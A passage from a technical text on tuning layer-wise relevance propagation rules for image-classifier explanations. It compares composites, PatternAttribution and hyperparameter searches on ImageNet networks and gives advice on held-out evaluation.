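Merging batch normalisation with neighbouring layers removes one common source of such differences. In *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022) measured the benefit on photographs from 50 ImageNet classes. It was largest for DenseNet-121. Batch normalisation comes before the ReLU in that network, so they first had to replace the ReLU with a version that has a shifted threshold. With the ε-rule in fully connected layers and the z⁺-rule in convolutional layers, merging raised the AOPC from 0.26 to 0.33 and lowered average sensitivity from 0.63 to 0.19. But it worsened the AOPC for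 EfficientNet-B0 with a version of the α = 2, β = 1 rule, from 0.29 to 0.20. Merging also cannot ensure invariance in every case, since the two networks described earlier contain no adjacent linear layers to merge.

### Properties that pull in opposite directions

The three small examples show what happens to different properties as γ rises in every layer.

| γ | Continuity ratio for the maximum (lower is better) | Relevance of the unused input (0 is correct) | Difference between cat and dog (higher is more class-sensitive) |
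|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 143 | 0 | 2.13 |
| 0.1 | 14 | 0.15 | 1.93 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 0.50 | 1.23 |
| Very large | 1.4 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Raising γ makes the explanation more continuous, but also more dependent on the implementation and less sensitive to the class. Conservation doesn't help in choosing between the rows, because they all satisfy it.

An explanation method can satisfy all the axioms of Sundararajan and colleagues and still be discontinuous, because continuity is not one of them. Hesse and colleagues prove that, in a ReLU network without biases, gradient × input equals integrated gradients with an all-zero reference input, and so satisfies the axioms. The network for the maximum has no biases, so integrated gradients make the same jump there as gradient × input.

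The conflict between continuity and invariance comes from using a single backward pass, not from the properties themselves. Shapley values with zero as the replacement value depend only on the function and change continuously when the function does. For the maximum at (1.01, 1), they are (0.51, 0.50), the same as under the z⁺-rule, and for the two networks that output $x_1$ they are (1, 0). They take far more computation. Sarpong and Commey also cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no feature-attribution method, however much computation it uses, can meet a certain small set of reasonable requirements at the same time.

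### Choosing rules by layer type

A user can apply different rows of the table to different layers, a combination called a composite. Montavon and colleagues described composites in a 2019 overview, and Kohlbrenner and colleagues developed them further in 2020.

Samek and colleagues explain the usual assignment of rules to layers. The z-rule follows the function and its gradient closely, which makes it noisy in deep networks, so they would use it only at the very top. They found that the ε-rule works well in fully connected layers and the uppermost convolutional layers. In the convolutional layers below, many stacked nonlinear operations make it hard to tell whether an individual pixel had a positive or a negative effect. Samek and colleagues therefore prefer to credit groups of pixels there, by favouring positive contributions with the γ-rule or with α = 1, β = 0. They use the zᴮ-rule for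 the pixel layer. For a coarser heatmap, a user can apply the "flat" rule from some intermediate layer downwards. It divides each neuron's relevance equally among its inputs, regardless of weights and activations.

These reasons are plausible, but they are mostly about what makes a heatmap readable. Pahde and colleagues compared two composites with α = 1, β = 0, which they call Excitation Backprop. The table shows their results after merging batch normalisation. For mass accuracy, the mask is a box that annotators drew around the object. Class similarity compares the heatmap with one for another class chosen at random.

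| Network and rules | AOPC (higher is better) | Mass accuracy (higher is better) | Average sensitivity (lower is better) | Class similarity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, α = 1, β = 0 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| VGG-16, α2β1 composite | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| VGG-16, ε- and z⁺-rules | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| EfficientNet-B0, α = 1, β = 0 | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
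| EfficientNet-B0, α2β1 composite | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| EfficientNet-B0, ε- and z⁺-rules | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.65 |

Combining the ε- and z⁺-rules looks like the safest default. Its AOPC is the best or tied for the best on both networks, and on VGG-16 it lowers the class similarity from 1.00 to 0.54 with hardly any loss of stability. The α2β1 composite is less predictable. It does well on VGG-16 and has the highest AOPC of the three on ResNet-18, which the table omits, but it has the lowest on EfficientNet-B0.

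Pahde and colleagues warn against overinterpreting class similarity. Merging often raised it, they argue, because the heatmaps focused more on the object and so looked more alike across classes. This does not explain a value of 1.00, which the ε-rule lowers without moving relevance off the object.

They also tested the DTD combination on the question-answering network from CLEVR-XAI. Class similarity was between 0.98 and 1.00 on simple and complex questions, with or without merging. This agrees with what Sixt and Landgraf found on their own version of the network. The result is more convincing because the team included Binder, Samek and Lapuschkin, who have helped develop LRP.

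### Learning the direction from data

PatternAttribution leaves less to the user. Sixt and Landgraf describe it as a response to the way the DTD rules handle noise in the input, and it learns the root points from data. The general formula for one neuron divides relevance in proportion to $v_i w_i$, where $v$ is the direction of the root search. A simple way to learn this direction is to measure how each input varies together with the neuron's output $y$ over the training data:

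$$v_i = \mathrm{Cov}(x_i,\ y).$$

In the suppressor example, the output $x_1 - x_2$ equals the signal. It varies with $x_1$ but is independent of $x_2$, which measures only noise, so the learned direction is a multiple of (1, 0). At the input (3, 1), where the signal is 2 and the noise is 1, the relevances are (2, 0). The root is (1, 1), which is what the sensors would produce with the same noise and no signal. If the noise enters the first sensor with the opposite sign, the learned direction still gives (2, 0), but the z⁺-rule does not.

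For finding which features are related to the label, this is clearly better than choosing the direction from the input domain, but it hides the suppressor from anyone checking the model.

The learned direction is also the same for every input. An active neuron therefore always divides its relevance in the same proportions, as it does under the w²-rule. The input affects only which neurons are active and how much relevance they hold. This may be why the heatmaps from data-driven methods barely resembled the individual images in the suppressor experiment by Wilming and colleagues.

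Learning the direction does not restore class sensitivity either, since PatternAttribution was among the methods that failed the tests by Sixt and colleagues.

### Searching for the best score

A user can also try many settings and keep the one with the best test score, instead of reasoning about layers. Pahde and colleagues did this for VGG-13. They divided its layers into four groups (lower, middle and upper convolutional layers, and fully connected layers) and chose γ for each group from 0, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 10. This gives 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations, or 2,592 when each is tried both with and without merging batch normalisation.

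Average sensitivity depended almost entirely on γ in the lowest group of layers, while class similarity depended mostly on γ in the fully connected layers. This supports the use of composites, because a high γ near the pixels can provide stability while a low γ at the top preserves differences between classes. High values in the lowest layers also gave less noisy heatmaps and good results for AOPC, localisation and sparseness, but the best combination otherwise differed between measures. Merging changed which γ in the lowest layers gave the best AOPC, so settings tuned on an unmerged network may not suit the merged one.

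The search showed how much the settings matter. Pahde and colleagues averaged each setting's effect over all the other settings and did not recommend a single combination for general use.

Zhang, Santacruz and colleagues (2025), in *EVO-LRP*, replaced the grid with an evolutionary search. The search draws 100 candidate settings at random, scores them, shifts the distribution towards the better ones and draws again, for up to 300 rounds. They used one rule for all layers of VGG-16 but let its parameter vary by layer, and tuned the parameters on 64 ImageNet photographs. They separately optimised sparseness, average sensitivity and faithfulness correlation, which compares the relevance of features with the network's response to hiding them.

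| Method | Faithfulness (higher is better) | Sparseness (higher is better) | Average sensitivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| z-rule, nothing to tune | 0.09 | 0.49 | 1.16 |
| ε-rule, tuned | 0.06 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| αβ-rule, tuned | 1.46 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| LIME | 2.24 | 0.48 | 0.62 |

In Zhang and colleagues' results, LIME scored higher on average for faithfulness than the tuned αβ-rule, although LIME's scores varied enormously between images. This contradicts their conclusion that the tuned rule beats the other methods on every measure. The faithfulness scores are also hard to interpret, because they define the measure as the absolute value of a correlation, which cannot exceed 1, yet report scores of 1.46 and 2.24.

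The comparison has no untuned αβ-rule, so some or all of the gain over the z-rule may come from changing the rule rather than from tuning. The ε-rule is a better test of the search, since a tiny ε reproduces the z-rule almost exactly. A successful search for faithfulness should therefore do at least as well as the z-rule, but the tuned ε-rule did worse, at 0.058 against 0.086. Either the search missed the better settings, or it found settings that worked for the 64 photographs but not for the rest.

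One result suggests that the measures conflict less than one might expect. Zhang and colleagues tuned the αβ-rule for faithfulness and sparseness together, and a single setting scored 1.44 and 0.67 respectively, nearly the same as the best scores from tuning for each separately. Letting the search choose a different type of rule for each layer brought no consistent benefit and took much more computation.

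The setting tuned for sparseness produced heatmaps that traced the outlines of objects. Zhang and colleagues take this as a hint that the network may recognise objects by their contours. But the edge detector in the test by Adebayo and colleagues drew outlines without any network, so the outlines in these heatmaps may equally come from the search. Zhang and colleagues' heatmaps for competing classes, such as a wine bottle and a French loaf in one photograph, did highlight different objects. However, they had subtracted the average heatmap over all classes from each one, so the tuned rule may not be the only reason for the difference.

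### Tuning and judging on the same measure

*Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) argues that automatic tuning is impossible for explanations, because no single measure captures their overall quality and the measures have parameters of their own. That is too strong as a general rule, since a user with a specific purpose can pick a measure that fits it. But the score of the selected setting then overstates the explanation's quality, for two reasons.

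Chance can make the best setting in a search look better than it is. If all 2,592 settings were equally good, and testing on a limited number of images gave each score an independent random error of about 0.01, the best score would be about 0.035 too high. That is as large as the gap between the best and worst AOPC for VGG-16 in the table of composites. The real effect is smaller because similar settings tend to do well on the same images, but the winner's score is still biased upwards. Scoring the winner once on new images removes this bias.

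Testing on held-out images does not help if the measure itself favours the wrong heatmaps. A search for the lowest average sensitivity favours heatmaps that ignore the input, and one for sparseness favours a single bright pixel. Maximising AOPC with black patches favours regions where black patches disrupt the network, whether or not it relied on what was there. Each fault would recur just as reliably on the held-out images, where the good score would look like confirmation, so only a test with different weaknesses can expose it.

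A sound procedure starts by establishing what the explanation is for. Rules that allow only positive relevance are unsuitable if users need to see evidence against a prediction, as are large values of ε if users will report that a region accounts for 70% of the score. The next step, before comparing any candidates, is to merge batch normalisation, confirm that the outputs have not changed, and check the pixel bounds. The candidates should include a standard composite, such as the ε-rule above the z⁺-rule, with the zᴮ-rule at the pixels. The list should be short, because the best of ten candidates is much less likely to have won by chance than the best of ten thousand.

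An analyst should split the images into a tuning set and a held-out set. Related images, such as several scans of one patient, must stay in the same set. The analyst should choose the setting with one measure on the tuning set only, and fix the details of that measure, including what replaces removed pixels, before looking at any results.

We can compare the tuned setting with the standard composite on each held-out image. Suppose tuning improves the AOPC by 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 between images. The standard error is then 0.005 for 400 images, so the gain is four standard errors. With only 64 images, the standard error is 0.0125 and the same gain could easily be due to chance.

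If the setting was tuned on the AOPC, the second test could compare heatmaps for two classes whose objects appear in different parts of a picture, or check whether heatmaps highlight a mark planted in the training data of a copy of the network. It should not be another removal test with a different filling, because that would also depend on how the network responds to altered images. If the tuned setting does worse than the standard composite on the second test, the standard composite is the better choice, unless that test measures something the users don't need.

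The EfficientNet-B0 results show why this step matters. Someone who picked a composite by class similarity alone would choose α2β1, which has a similarity of 0.51 against 0.65 for the other composite, and would probably make the same choice after testing on new photographs. But α2β1 has the worse AOPC. Removing the regions it ranks highest lowers the score by only 0.20 on average, against 0.30 for the other composite.
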